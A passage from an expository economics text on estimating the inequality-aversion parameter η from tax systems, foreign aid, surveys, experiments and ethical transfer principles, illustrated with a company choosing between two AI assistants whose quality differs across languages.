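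An analyst who estimates η by assuming equal sacrifice and then puts it in a social welfare function is taking a number from one theory of justice and using it in another. Someone who wanted to maximize total utility, and didn't have to worry about incentives, would never impose equal sacrifices. They would take money from the richest first, since the richest miss it least, and then move down the income scale. Del Campo and colleagues add that equal sacrifice can conflict with the Pareto principle, under which a change that benefits someone and harms nobody is an improvement.

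### One number for Britain

Groom and Maddison combined their estimates with an earlier one from surveys of life satisfaction. The pooled estimate is 1.53, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. The interval excludes 1, the value the British government was using to appraise public projects. This method weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error, and the last column shows the resulting weights.

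| Evidence | η | Standard error | Share of the pooled figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice, 2000–2010 | 1.52 | 0.05 | 85% |
| Equal sacrifice, 1948–2007 | 1.57 | 0.48 | 1% |
| Saving | 1.58 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Insurance | 2.19 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Demand for food | 3.57 | 2.19 | under 0.1% |
| Life satisfaction | 1.32 | 0.17 | 7% |

So the pooled figure mostly reflects the recent tax estimate. That estimate has a tiny standard error because a single η fits the British tax schedule closely, but the standard error doesn't account for the possibility that the schedule has nothing to do with equal sacrifice. The other five estimates average 1.60, with an interval from 1.38 to 1.82, so the evidence for a British value above 1 doesn't depend on the recent tax estimate.

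Whether the methods agree is less clear. Groom and Maddison couldn't reject the hypothesis that all six measure the same number, but the p-value was 0.076, not far above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The estimate from food is also so imprecise that it is compatible with almost any value.

Even this much precision may not settle a practical choice. The pooled figure of 1.53 is appropriate if the estimates differ only by chance, but the average should be 1.59 if the methods themselves may produce different values. The threshold for the company choosing between two assistants was about 1.54, so it would release the uneven version at 1.53 and the even one at 1.59, supposing for now that a value estimated on incomes can apply to quality scores.

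### The inverse optimum

In optimal income tax theory, a government with a given concern for equality weighs the benefits of redistribution against the earnings it discourages. The inverse-optimum method instead assumes the existing tax is optimal and infers the weights on rich and poor that would make it so. Isaak and Jessen (2023), in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*, give the condition that determines these weights: at the optimum, the cost of providing one euro to a group equals the benefit to that group times its weight.

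The weight on top earners illustrates this. Suppose people who earn more than $200,000 earn $600,000 on average, and the government raises the top rate from 50 to 51 percent. If nobody changed their behaviour, each would pay an average of $4,000 more, which is 1 percent of the $400,000 above the threshold. But they now keep 49 cents of an extra dollar instead of 50, or 2 percent less, so they may earn less. Let e be the percentage by which earnings fall when the share people keep falls by 1 percent. If e is 0.25, earnings fall by 0.5 percent, or $3,000. The government loses about $1,500 in tax on those earnings, so it gains only about $2,500 overall. The average top earner is still about $4,000 worse off, because the work they gave up was barely worth doing at that tax rate.

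If 50 percent really is the best rate, a small increase must be neither good nor bad. A dollar in a top earner's hands must then be worth 2,500/4,000, or 0.625, of a dollar of public money. In general,

g = 1 − a · e · t / (1 − t)

where g is the weight on top earners, t is the top rate, and a is their average income divided by the part of it above the threshold, here 600,000/400,000 or 1.5. With e at 0.5 instead of 0.25, earnings fall by $6,000, the government keeps only $1,000 of the $4,000, and g is 0.25.

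This is a leaky bucket again, with 37.5 percent lost when e is 0.25 and 75 percent lost when e is 0.5. η also depends on how much richer the top earners are. If they consume ten times as much as a person whose weight is 1, then 10^(−η) = g, and the same tax schedule implies an η of about 0.2 in the first case and about 0.6 in the second.

The method turns a change in a factual belief, about how strongly the rich react to tax, into a conclusion about values. A researcher who thinks they react strongly has to conclude that the government cares a lot about equality, because it accepts such a large loss in order to redistribute. If e were above two-thirds, g would be negative, as if the government wanted top earners to be poorer for its own sake. More likely, the tax rate would be higher than suits anyone's purposes, since cutting it would then bring in more revenue.

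The equal-sacrifice formula gives a third value for the same tax schedule. If these top earners pay 20 percent on their first $200,000, their average rate is 40 percent, and the formula gives ln(0.5)/ln(0.6), or about 1.36, compared with the earlier values of 0.2 and 0.6.

### Weights from actual tax systems

In *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, Hendren (2020) used all American income tax returns for 2012 to estimate weights for the whole range of incomes. The full formula also accounts for people who start or stop working and for people who work less because a tax cut has made them better off. An extra dollar for the lowest earners costs the government about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to collect larger tax credits. A dollar of tax cuts for the highest earners costs about $0.65, because they earn more and pay tax on it. The American tax system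 is therefore best for a government that gives an extra dollar for the lowest earners about 1.77 times the weight of an extra dollar for the highest earners.

That is a small difference for such a large gap in living standards. A ratio of 1.77 means an η of about 0.25 if the top group consumes ten times as much as the bottom group, and about 0.15 if it consumes fifty times as much. A judge with an η of 0.25 would refuse a transfer from someone five times as rich as the recipient if more than a third of the money was lost along the way. American taxes look much more egalitarian under equal sacrifice, which gives an η above 1 for any schedule where tax rises faster than income.

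Hendren's weights are closer to prices, and he doesn't present them as an ethical view. The government could make the tax schedule less progressive and turn $1 for the poor into $1.77 for the rich, so a policy that gives the poor $1 at a cost of $1.50 to the rich is cheaper than redistributing through the tax system. Using the weights this way doesn't require believing that Congress got the tax code right.

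Other studies have found weights that ethical theories are unlikely to recommend. Isaak and Jessen (2026), in *Measuring Redistributive Preferences Implicit in Tax Policy*, simulated small tax reductions in Germany for households at different incomes and calculated what each would cost after people changed how much they worked. The implied value of an extra euro for the bottom tenth is roughly three times that of an extra euro at the median. This ratio corresponds to an η of 1 if the median household consumes three times as much as one in the bottom tenth, or about 1.6 if it consumes twice as much.

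But the German weights don't fall steadily with income, and no positive η can produce weights that rise as people get richer. At low to middle incomes, couples also have markedly higher weights than singles. Isaak and Jessen trace this to how couples divide their work. When a tax cut targets those incomes, some better-off couples reduce their hours, especially the second earner's, so the reform costs the government more. The method infers a high weight from a high cost, so it rates the couples as especially deserving without any legislator having thought so. When Isaak and Jessen replaced their model of work decisions with a simpler, standard one, the inferred preferences changed materially, especially those between couples and singles.

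An economist could respond that the German tax system contains mistakes and that the method is a good way to find them. That seems right, and Isaak and Jessen do use the method to look for reforms that would leave everyone better off. But the weights are evidence about values only on the assumption that the tax system has no such mistakes. In *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016) applied the method to American taxes from 1979 to 2010 and faced a similar choice. Either the results undermine the method as a source of ethical standards, or some of the assumptions economists routinely make when they evaluate welfare are wrong.

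*The Welfare of Nations* (Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues, 2025) models a tax system as reflecting the views of several groups, rather than one judge, who disagree about how the government should value everyone else's welfare. Society's welfare function combines these views according to each group's political weight. The paper estimates both the groups' views and the combination from a country's public debt and its taxes on capital, labour and consumption. In such a model, revealed inequality aversion can change when one group gains political weight relative to another, even if nobody has changed their mind about equality.

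### The 2024 review

Del Campo and colleagues collected the published estimates of η in 2024. They searched two academic databases for work on the social value of extra consumption, found 830 papers and read 147 in full. With some additions from the papers' references, they ended up with 24 studies and 435 estimates based on actual or hypothetical choices. They kept every estimate unless its own authors had called it wrong.

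The 435 estimates are far from independent. The average study supplies about 18 of them, for different years, countries or income brackets, and several economists worked on more than one study. In the 2021 working-paper version, Del Campo and colleagues plotted the estimates by author and found no general bias, although the high equal-sacrifice values come mainly from one economist's work on Australia.

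All but one of the studies give values above zero, and there is little support for values above 3. The results vary with the kind of decision. Estimates from income taxes, consumption taxes and surveys about whole income distributions are around 1 or higher, mostly between 1 and 2. Estimates from foreign aid, fines and surveys about transfers between particular people are 1 or lower. Whether the choices were real or hypothetical made no visible difference.

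In the 2021 version, Del Campo and colleagues looked for other explanations of the spread. Richer countries had slightly higher values, and the average fell from about 2 in the 1970s to about 1.5 in the 2000s, but estimates for similar countries and years differed by much more than this. Nearly all the countries were rich, so we know little about how averse people in poor countries are to inequality.

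Most of the studies measure income, whereas welfare functions usually concern consumption. If rich people save a larger share of what they earn, incomes are more unequal than consumption, and Del Campo and colleagues derive a correction. When income rises by ζ percent for each 1 percent of consumption, the value for consumption is

η = 1 + ζ · (η for income − 1)

With ζ at 1.2, an income value of 1.5 becomes 1.6 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.4. The correction moves every estimate further from 1, so it widens the gap between the tax and aid estimates.

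### How aid produces a low value

Del Campo and colleagues added their own estimates from aid, using reports of how much money was lost on the way. For American aid to education in Zambia, the loss was 94 percent. Comparing consumption per person in the two countries, they got an η of 0.65. This corresponds to a consumption ratio of about 75, since 75^(−0.65) is 0.06, the share of the aid that arrived. For other donors to Zambian education, the values run from 0.52 for Norway to 0.74 for Japan.

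Donors who tolerate a loss of 94 percent still show little aversion to inequality, because the gap in living standards is so large. At an η of 1, a donor country 75 times as rich as the recipient would accept any loss up to 98.7 percent, and would keep giving until the two countries were much closer in living standards. Actual donors stop after giving a small fraction of their income.

The calculation assumes that donors know about the leak and give until the last dollar is only just worthwhile. An American official who believed that half of the money would arrive, and still gave the same amount, would have an η of about 0.16. The economist Richard Tol, who estimated η from aid in 2010, thought the true loss unobservable and tried values from zero to 95 percent. Del Campo and colleagues found reports of losses averaging 79 percent, which narrows Tol's results to between 0.39 and 0.55. But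 those reports measure very different things. The lowest figure, 8 percent, counts only aid that local elites moved to offshore accounts.

British policy also implies low values of η. Evans (2008), in *The marginal social valuation of income for the UK*, inferred η from Britain's foreign aid and from proposals to make fines depend on income. In the 2024 review, the estimates from both kinds of evidence are at or below 1. These estimates used the equal-sacrifice method, so the low values for aid aren't just a product of the leaky-bucket method.

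### Why taxes and aid disagree

One of the two explanations Del Campo and colleagues offer is that people judge a transfer differently when they can see who loses. A tax schedule or an income distribution affects everybody, so no single person stands out as the loser. In foreign aid, the loser is clearly the donor country, and in a survey about moving money from one person to another, it is the person whose money is taken. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, which could make them reluctant to approve such transfers.

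The other explanation is distance. People may support redistribution at home as part of a social contract that they expect to give them a better society, while foreign aid depends on altruism or an indirect interest in a stable world.

The evidence somewhat favours the visible-loser explanation. Fines give low values even though they are domestic, and surveys about transfers between individuals also give low values. By contrast, one survey that asked people to compare distributions of income across the whole world found values between 2 and 3, although many of the gains would have gone to foreigners. Distance alone explains neither result, but it probably still matters for aid, where both explanations apply.

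The choice of method may also explain part of the gap. Most of the tax estimates in the review use equal sacrifice, which gives a value above 1 for any progressive tax. Hendren's American weights, which aren't among the 435 estimates, also come from a tax system, but they imply values as low as those from aid. Economists who say that tax systems imply an η between 1 and 2 are therefore relying heavily on Mill's principle of equal sacrifice.

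If distance does matter, the low values from aid are not really measurements of inequality aversion. Suppose Americans have an η of 1.5 toward each other, in line with the tax estimates, but give a foreigner's welfare only a fraction w of the weight of a compatriot's. Aid to Zambia with 94 percent lost is just worthwhile when

w · 0.06 · 75^1.5 = 1

which makes w about 1/39. The same aid budget fits a donor who treats everyone alike and has an η of 0.65, and a donor who is much more averse to inequality but counts a Zambian as one thirty-ninth of an American. The budget can't tell us which one we are looking at.

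The welfare functions that use η ignore who has which score, so a developer who copies the value of 0.65 from foreign aid may be mistaking a preference for compatriots for a mild aversion to inequality. Del Campo and colleagues see a similar tension in climate policy. Governments are unlikely to use a much higher η for the climate than for aid, but using one value at home and another abroad contradicts the principle that all human beings count equally. They don't recommend a single best value, but they find that 1, the most common choice in climate economics, is within the plausible range. Economists have rarely given much justification for that choice.

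### What the British Treasury's reviewers did with the evidence

A government that wants a revealed value still has to decide what to do with estimates that disagree. In June 2026 Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, who had found 1.5 with Maddison, published *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the British Treasury. Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend raising η from 1 to 1.25 for discounting. They want the same figure for the weights officials put on gains to richer and poorer people, though they call this a convention for simplicity.

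Freeman and Groom give most weight to evidence about choices for society as a whole. Tax schedules qualify because governments have to defend them in public and they last for years. Freeman and Groom don't read them literally, because a schedule also reflects how much revenue the government needs, how easily people avoid tax, and political bargaining. They use evidence from saving and insurance, and foreign evidence such as aid, only to check the result.

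Freeman and Groom say that the British estimates, taken at face value, support a value of about 1.5. They chose 1.25 because several of those estimates come from private behaviour and because surveys of opinion gave lower values. The median answer was 1 in their own survey, or 1.4 among the experts, and 1.25 in a study of philosophers. When the giver is twice as rich as the recipient, lowering the value from 1.5 to 1.25 reduces the largest acceptable loss from 65 to 58 percent. Freeman and Groom describe their figure as a deliberate calibration rather than an estimate from any single method, and the Treasury is free to reject it.

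## What people say in surveys and experiments

In a survey, researchers can specify details that are unclear in a foreign-aid budget, such as how rich each person is and how much money is lost in the transfer, and ask people what they would do. But the stated values of inequality aversion vary as widely as the revealed ones. For income alone, they range from about 0.1 to more than 3, and much of the difference comes from how researchers frame the question.

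### Two questions for the same Finns

In a leaky-transfer question, the researcher describes a payment from a richer person to a poorer one and raises the share lost in the transfer until the respondent no longer approves. In a 1999 study of students in two countries, Amiel, Creedy and Hurn found a median η between 0.1 and 0.2. A respondent with an η of 0.2 would reject a transfer from someone five times as rich as the recipient if more than about 28 percent was lost.

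Other researchers describe two societies, one richer on average and the other more equal, and ask people which is better. Carlsson and colleagues had Swedish students choose a society for an imaginary grandchild. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports that questions about societies give values for inequality aversion from 1 to over 3, while questions about leaky transfers usually give values between 0.1 and 0.5.

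Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007), in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, put both kinds of question to the same random sample of Finnish adults, which ruled out differences between studies' participants as the explanation for the gap. They mailed their questionnaire to 3,000 people in 2006, and 45 percent replied.

Respondents to the transfer question said whether they would still favour higher taxes on people with more than €3,300 a month after tax, to help people with less than €800, if only €25 of every €100 reached the poor. The stated reasons for the loss were that high earners might work less and that administration costs money. Different respondents saw different amounts reaching the poor: €50, €25, €6 or €1.50. Since the rich group had about four times the income of the poor group, these are the break-even amounts for an η of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

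Even when €50 of every €100 got through, only 30 percent of respondents said yes, while 36 percent said no and the rest couldn't say. Pirttilä and Uusitalo therefore put the median η below 0.5. But support fell only to 24 percent when just €1.50 of every €100 got through. Many people seem to have been for or against taxing the rich largely regardless of the loss, so their answers are weak evidence of how large a loss they would accept.

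The other question was about wage negotiations with two possible outcomes. In one version, the choice was between these monthly wages:

| | Low earner | Middle earner | High earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| More equal | €1,570 | €2,340 | €3,480 |
| Less equal | €1,540 | €2,580 | €4,340 |

In the less equal outcome, the low earner gets €30 a month less and the other two get €240 and €860 more. Yet 58 percent of respondents preferred the more equal wages and only 19 percent the less equal ones. Pirttilä and Uusitalo conclude that the median η is above 3. If we give the three earners equal weight, η must be above 5 to justify the majority's choice.

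So the same population has an η below 0.5 on one question and above 3 on the other. Of the 505 people who rejected the transfer, 320 chose the more equal wages. In the abstract of the journal version, *A 'Leaky Bucket' in the Real World*, Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2010) write that the estimates "depend dramatically" on how researchers measure inequality aversion.

Loss aversion, the reluctance to impose a visible loss, could produce this pattern. Del Campo and colleagues use it to explain the low values from transfers, but in the wage question it would raise the estimate. The more equal wages were close to the actual Finnish ones, although Pirttilä and Uusitalo didn't tell respondents so. The question presented the alternative as a rise in income differences, so the visible loss fell on low earners. Someone who simply dislikes taking money from people who already have it would reject both the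 tax and the new wages, and would appear to have a very low η in the first case and a very high η in the second.

Views about who deserves help may also have affected the answers. Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that people can support fair pay for workers and still oppose unconditional transfers to people who don't work. Their data give this some support. People who thought poverty was the poor's own fault were less likely to favour the transfer, but the link with the wage question was not statistically significant. The leak was also easier to see in the transfer question, because in the wage question respondents had to work out for themselves how much income the more equal wages would cost.

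Self-interest affected answers about the transfer much more than answers about wages. The transfer was supported by 40 percent of those who would have received it and 10 percent of those who would have paid for it. In the wage question, a respondent's own gain or loss had no statistically significant effect. The high value for wages therefore doesn't seem to come from low earners favoring a raise for themselves.

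The answers to both questions still predicted people's views on progressive taxes and most kinds of welfare benefits, even after Pirttilä and Uusitalo accounted for income, education and political position. People who favour equality on one question tend to favour it elsewhere, but neither question measures how much they would give up for it in general.

### Behind a veil of ignorance

Respondents who know their own income may choose what suits them. One remedy is the veil of ignorance, associated with the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. People choose how a society should share its wealth before they know their own position in it. This makes the choice impartial, but it again mixes inequality aversion with risk aversion.

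Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2018), in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, separated concern for equality from risk aversion with paired choices for real money. In one task, participants divided a budget between a rich and a poor position, knowing they had an equal chance of getting either and a stranger would get the other. Raising the poor position cost the rich one more than the poor one gained. With a budget of 80 and a price of three to one, a participant could choose 20 for each, 10 and 50, or nothing and 80. The other task offered the same amounts and chances without the stranger. If someone gave more to the poor position than to the unlucky outcome of the private gamble, the difference reflected a concern for equality.

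Ninety-two students at Xiamen University made 40 such pairs of choices. The average difference between the two tasks was close to zero, as would be expected if choices behind the veil reflected only attitudes to risk. But the average combined students who responded in opposite ways. By one classification, 33 percent favoured equality more strongly when a stranger was involved, 28 percent favoured it less, and 17 percent behaved the same way in both tasks. The rest didn't fit any of these groups.

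An estimate from behind the veil can therefore reflect mostly risk aversion, even if many participants care about inequality. Heufer and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Traub and co-authors, in which people on average made more equal choices as outside planners than as members of the society. The outside planner's position is the relevant one for the company with two assistants.

### Rating gains in life satisfaction

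Layard and Oparina asked people directly how much a gain in life satisfaction matters at each level, without using transfers or gambles. People report life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,068 British adults for the study between 14 and 19 August 2025.

Respondents first rated their own lives and read how the rest of the country answers. They then answered the main question, which was how important it is to help someone move from 3 to 4, from 4 to 5, and so on up to 10, if helping someone move from 2 to 3 is worth 100 units. For each step, they set a dial between 0 ("not at all important") and 100 ("very important"). The table shows the median answers alongside the weights that an η of 0.48 would produce if the first step counts as 100.

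| Step | Median answer | Weight at η = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 82 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 64 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 59 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 55 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 | 51 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 49 |

In Atkinson's formula, the logarithm of a gain's weight falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the starting score rises, with a slope of −η. Layard and Oparina estimated η by fitting this line to the seven answers each person gave freely, leaving out the fixed first step. Median regression, which keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the result, gave an η of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.013. Ordinary regression, which fits averages, gave 0.62.

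At an inequality aversion of 0.48, social welfare is roughly the sum of the square roots of people's life satisfaction, which is enough to change decisions. Layard and Oparina compare a policy that moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 with an equally costly one that moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second is better if every point gained counts equally, but the first is better, by 100,000 to 75,000, if each point is weighted by 100 for the first group and 50 for the second.

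When asked afterwards whether the questions had made sense, 21 percent of respondents chose "not at all", the lowest of five answers. Their estimated η was −0.10, because people who struggled tended to give every step the same importance. For the two groups that understood best, η was 0.68 and 0.61, and both estimates were close to 1 under ordinary regression. The full-sample figure of 0.48 may therefore be too low.

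But it isn't obvious that a researcher should discard the confused answers. A convinced utilitarian would also assign equal importance to every step. Education was the main predictor of finding the questions clear, so excluding people who found them unclear would give the less educated a smaller say in what counts as the public's view.

Inequality aversion also varied between groups. It was 0.53 among people who rated their own lives at 7 and 0.14 among those who rated them at 10. It was 0.55 among people under 35 and 0.36 among those over 55, though this difference almost disappeared in ordinary regression. Respondents who gave to charity were more averse to inequality than those who didn't, which suggests that the answers are somewhat related to behaviour.

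### Gambles on the same scale

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, also studied life satisfaction in Britain and found far stronger aversion. Their 300 participants read about five imaginary people whose work, relationships and fitness ranged from very bad to excellent. The median ratings of these lives were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

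Participants then took the role of a policymaker. They might choose between a policy that put everyone at 4 and one that put half the population at 6 and half at 2. If they kept refusing the unequal policy, the share who would end up at 2 fell to one in five, then one in ten, one in a hundred and finally one in a million. Participants knew that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose, so this was also a choice behind a veil.

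Suppose someone refuses when one person in five would lose but accepts when it is one in ten. Cooper and colleagues place the break-even share between the two, at about 14 percent. At that share the losses and gains balance, so

0.14 × (value of moving from 2 to 4) = 0.86 × (value of moving from 4 to 6)

which makes the lower step about six times as valuable as the upper one. When Cooper and colleagues averaged each person's answers, leaving out gambles that involved death, the median ratio was 4.

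Layard and Oparina compare the two studies by chaining these ratios. If each two-point step is worth a quarter of the one below and the step from 2 to 4 counts as 100, the next steps are worth 25, about 6 and less than 2. Combining the participants' answers in other ways gives 7.4 or 12.8 for the final step, from 8 to 10. In Layard and Oparina's own survey, the weights from 2 to 4 total 183 and those from 8 to 10 total 99, so the top step is worth 54 on the same basis. Atkinson's formula gives 54 when η is about 0.5, and gives the figures from the gambles when η is between about 1.8 and 3.5.

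Risk aversion accounts for part of this difference. The same participants also faced gambles about their own lives, framed as medical decisions, and there the median ratio was 2.2. Nearly three-quarters were more averse to inequality in society than to risk for themselves. Dividing 4 by 2.2 roughly removes personal risk aversion and leaves a ratio of about 1.8 per step. At that ratio, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth about 17, still far below 54.

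People also tend to treat tiny probabilities as larger than they are, which would make them refuse a policy that harms one person in 10,000. Cooper and colleagues tested how much this could matter using British life satisfaction, which averages 7.45. By the median participant's answers, the actual distribution was only as good as everyone being at 5.69, a loss of 1.76 points to inequality. After they corrected for typical overweighting of small chances, the largest loss on any of their measures was 0.74. The correction is partly guesswork, because nobody has measured the overweighting of chances below one in a hundred.

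The answer formats probably widened the gap as well. In Layard and Oparina's survey, anyone who thought the first step ten times as urgent as the last had to set the dial at 10, close to "not at all important", for a person who still had something to gain. Many people would hesitate to do that, so their answers would understate their aversion to inequality. Cooper and colleagues began with even odds and only lowered the share of losers, so participants could express strong aversion to inequality but had almost no way to express the opposite.

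Misunderstanding explains much less. Even respondents who understood Layard and Oparina's questions well had an estimated η of 0.6 to 0.7, or about 1 using ordinary regression, well below any estimate from the gambles.

### Health, with and without income

Someone who wants to help the less healthy may really want to help the poor, who tend to be less healthy. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, separated these concerns by asking the same questions twice. In June 2025 they asked 1,101 Dutch adults to choose between two health programmes. One group in the population could expect 74 years of life in good health and the other 62. Programme A added 7 years for the healthier group and 3 for the less healthy one. Programme B added 3 years for the healthier group, and its benefit to the less healthy group fell from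 8 years to 2 over seven questions.

The point at which someone switches from B to A determines η. The median respondent still chose B when it gave the less healthy group 5 years, but not when it gave them 4. They were therefore willing to give up about 2.5 of the 10 years that A would have added in total, which implies an η of 5.36.

In the first round, respondents were told only about the groups' health. In the second, the numbers were the same, but the groups were the poorest and richest fifths of the population. The median was 5.36 both times, so most of the concern was about ill health itself. About 52 percent of respondents answered both rounds the same way, while 31 percent gave up more health when the less healthy group was poor and 18 percent gave up less.

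These results come from the 472 people who passed checks on comprehension, speed and consistency. Among respondents who did badly on the checks, a fifth always chose the more equal programme and nearly as many always chose the less equal one. Both patterns were rare among the most careful respondents. Confusion can therefore make people who are choosing between two programmes look like extreme egalitarians or like people who want more inequality. In Layard and Oparina's survey, confusion made people look indifferent to inequality.

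Medians from similar health surveys elsewhere range from 3.5 in Norway to 11 in England and 27 in Australia, though the studies also differed in their wording and in how strictly they screened respondents. Estimates also depend on how individual responses are combined. *Aversion to Health Inequality* (Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti, 2023) reports a British experiment in which 337 people divided resources among three patients, some of whom benefited more from treatment than others. Fitting a single η to everyone's choices gave 1.4, while estimating a separate η for each participant gave a median of 3.2. Deciding which estimate represents the public isn't a statistical question.

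### Whether the public has one value

Most participants in these studies prefer less inequality. In the Dutch study, 89 percent would sacrifice some total health for a more equal distribution, and 87 percent of Cooper and colleagues' participants were averse to inequality in life satisfaction. Political views were related to attitudes toward income inequality. Carlsson and colleagues found left-wing voters more averse to it, and right-wing Finns were less keen on both the transfer and the equal wages. But Cooper and colleagues found no relation between politics and aversion to unequal life satisfaction. They think this lack of a political divide could make it simpler to design AI systems that reflect human values, though they also recommend human supervision for any system that needs numbers for inequality aversion.

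The agreement doesn't extend to the value of η, which is 5.36 in the Dutch estimate for health and 0.48 in the British estimate for life satisfaction. The Dutch figure means that a year of health counts 2.6 times as much for the group at 62 as for the group at 74. The British figure, which comes from the median respondent, means that a point of life satisfaction counts about twice as much for someone at 2 as for someone at 9. Both groups of respondents gave the worse-off roughly two to three times the weight. The η values differ so much because 74 is only 1.2 times 62, while 9 is 4.5 times 2. With an η of 5.36, a point for the person at 2 would count more than 3,000 times as much as a point for the person at 9, rather than about twice as much.

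People could reasonably care more about unequal health than about unequal satisfaction. But the similar weights suggest that people may instead give the worse-off a moderate priority in general, without paying much attention to the size of the gap. In that case, η partly depends on the range of numbers the researcher chose to show them.

The Finnish results are harder to reconcile with a single value, because the same respondents were asked about income both times. Pirttilä and Uusitalo conclude that inequality aversion exists but isn't a universal parameter, and that society probably needs different values for different situations. The evidence supports this conclusion. A survey can measure how people would settle a particular trade-off described in a particular way, but the resulting number is much less reliable when used elsewhere.

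A company that wants its users' opinion on the two assistants would therefore do better to ask about the assistants than to borrow an η from a survey on taxes or health. The answers would probably still depend on how it worded the question. If it asks whether speakers of the major language should give up 0.30 of quality so that speakers of the minor one can gain 0.15, the Finnish answers suggest that many people will say no. If it shows them the two versions side by side and asks which is better, more of them will probably choose the even one.

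## What ethical principles require

The prescriptive approach derives η from principles of fairness instead of from surveys or tax schedules. Each principle describes a kind of change that a fair judge should always welcome. Most give a lower bound on η, and a few give an exact value.

### Transfers from richer to poorer

The weakest of them is the Pigou–Dalton principle, which in its strict form requires only that η be above 0. It counts any transfer from a richer person to a poorer one as an improvement, provided that nothing is lost in the transfer and the two don't swap ranks.

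Many people reject this principle. In *Does the Gini index represent*, Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) asked a representative sample of the French population whether such transfers reduce inequality, and up to 60 percent rejected the idea. Three other kinds of transfer gained more support, especially those that promoted solidarity among people on lower incomes. One reason may be that an ordinary transfer can take from someone who isn't rich. If three people have 10, 40 and 100 and the middle one gives 10 to the poorest, those two become more equal, but the middle one falls further behind the richest. A poll can't refute an ethical principle, but these results make it harder to call this one self-evident.

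The transfer principle can also conflict with the Pareto principle when people have several goods and different tastes. Trannoy and Fleurbaey think this conflict is so severe that anyone who insists on the Pareto principle must radically revise the usual egalitarian principles. The conflict doesn't arise when a single number describes how well each person does, as in a machine objective with one score per user.

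The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel proposed two stronger principles in *Transfer principles and inequality aversion, with an application to optimal growth* (2001). Under one of them, the proportional transfer principle, it is an improvement if a richer person loses some percentage of their income and a poorer person gains the same percentage of theirs, as long as the richer person doesn't end up poorer than the other. The poorer person gains less money than the richer one loses, because the percentage applies to a smaller income. Dubois proves in *A note on the normative content of the Atkinson inequality aversion parameter* (2016) that Atkinson's formula satisfies this principle only when η is above 2.

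Suppose two people have incomes of $10,000 and $30,000, and a transfer changes each by 50 percent, leaving both with $15,000. The richer person loses $15,000 and the poorer one gains $5,000. At η = 2, Atkinson's total is minus the sum of one over each income. In thousands of dollars, it is −(1/10 + 1/30) before the transfer and −(1/15 + 1/15) afterwards, and both equal −4/30. A judge with an η of 2 is therefore indifferent, and one with a lower η prefers the original incomes. Under the principle, the transfer is an improvement, so η must be above 2.

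No other example raises the bound. Let the poorer person have x, the richer person have y, and the percentage, written as a fraction, be k. At η = 2, the poorer person's gain is worth k/[(1 + k)x] and the richer person's loss is worth k/[(1 − k)y]. The gain is larger whenever (1 − k)y is larger than (1 + k)x, that is, when the richer person is still richer after the transfer.

Fleurbaey and Michel's weaker principle calculates the percentages from what people have after the transfer. With 10 percent and the same starting incomes, the poorer person ends up with about $11,110 and the richer one with about $27,270. The product of their incomes rises by 1 percent, so a judge with an η of 1 approves. In general, the product rises by a factor of 1/(1 − k²). Dubois proves that the weaker principle holds whenever η is at least 1.

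For ordinary transfers, the two principles are much closer than their bounds of 1 and 2 on η suggest. Dubois illustrates them with 2012 incomes in Montpellier, France, where households in the second-lowest tenth had about €11,810 and those in the second-highest had €35,644. Under the stronger principle, a transfer in which the richer household gives up 4 percent of its income and the poorer gains 4 percent of its own loses 67 percent of the money. This transfer lowers social welfare slightly at η = 1 and raises it at η = 1.5, with a break-even value of about 1.04. The stronger principle's bound is 2 because it also covers transfers that make the two incomes equal.

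Both principles treat an exchange of equal percentages as fair, and it isn't clear why we should. Suppose someone with $1 million gives up 10 percent so that someone with $10,000 can gain 10 percent. The first person loses $100,000 and the second gains $1,000, so $99,000 disappears. People who think that wasteful will reject the principles, which leaves only those who were already strongly averse to inequality. The principles make that aversion more explicit but give little independent reason to adopt it.

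Applied to quality scores, these principles lead to different conclusions about the two assistants. Switching to the even version raises the minor language's score by 37.5 percent and lowers the major language's by 33.3 percent, so the stronger principle favours the switch. As percentages of the final scores, the gain is 27 percent and the loss is 50 percent, so the weaker principle does not settle the choice.

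### Solidarity and envy

Buchholz and Schumacher (2008), in *Discounting and Welfare Analysis Over Time*, looked for principles that would settle the value of η in the dispute over the Stern Review. They imagined two generations, the first of which can invest for the second. Their first principle is that when investment becomes more productive, the policy that maximizes social welfare should leave neither generation worse off than before. Del Campo and colleagues call this solidarity and reinterpret it for a leaky transfer between two countries. If less of the transfer is lost on the way, both the donor and the recipient should benefit.

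Suppose that the donor starts with 100 and the recipient with nothing, and that the donor must give up m units for each unit that arrives. A planner keeps transferring until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs, which happens when

(donor's consumption / recipient's consumption)^η = m

The table shows the best policy when 75 percent leaks (m = 4) and when 50 percent leaks (m = 2).

| η | Donor, 75% leak | Recipient, 75% leak | Donor, 50% leak | Recipient, 50% leak |
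|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 5 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 12.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 41.4 | 29.3 |

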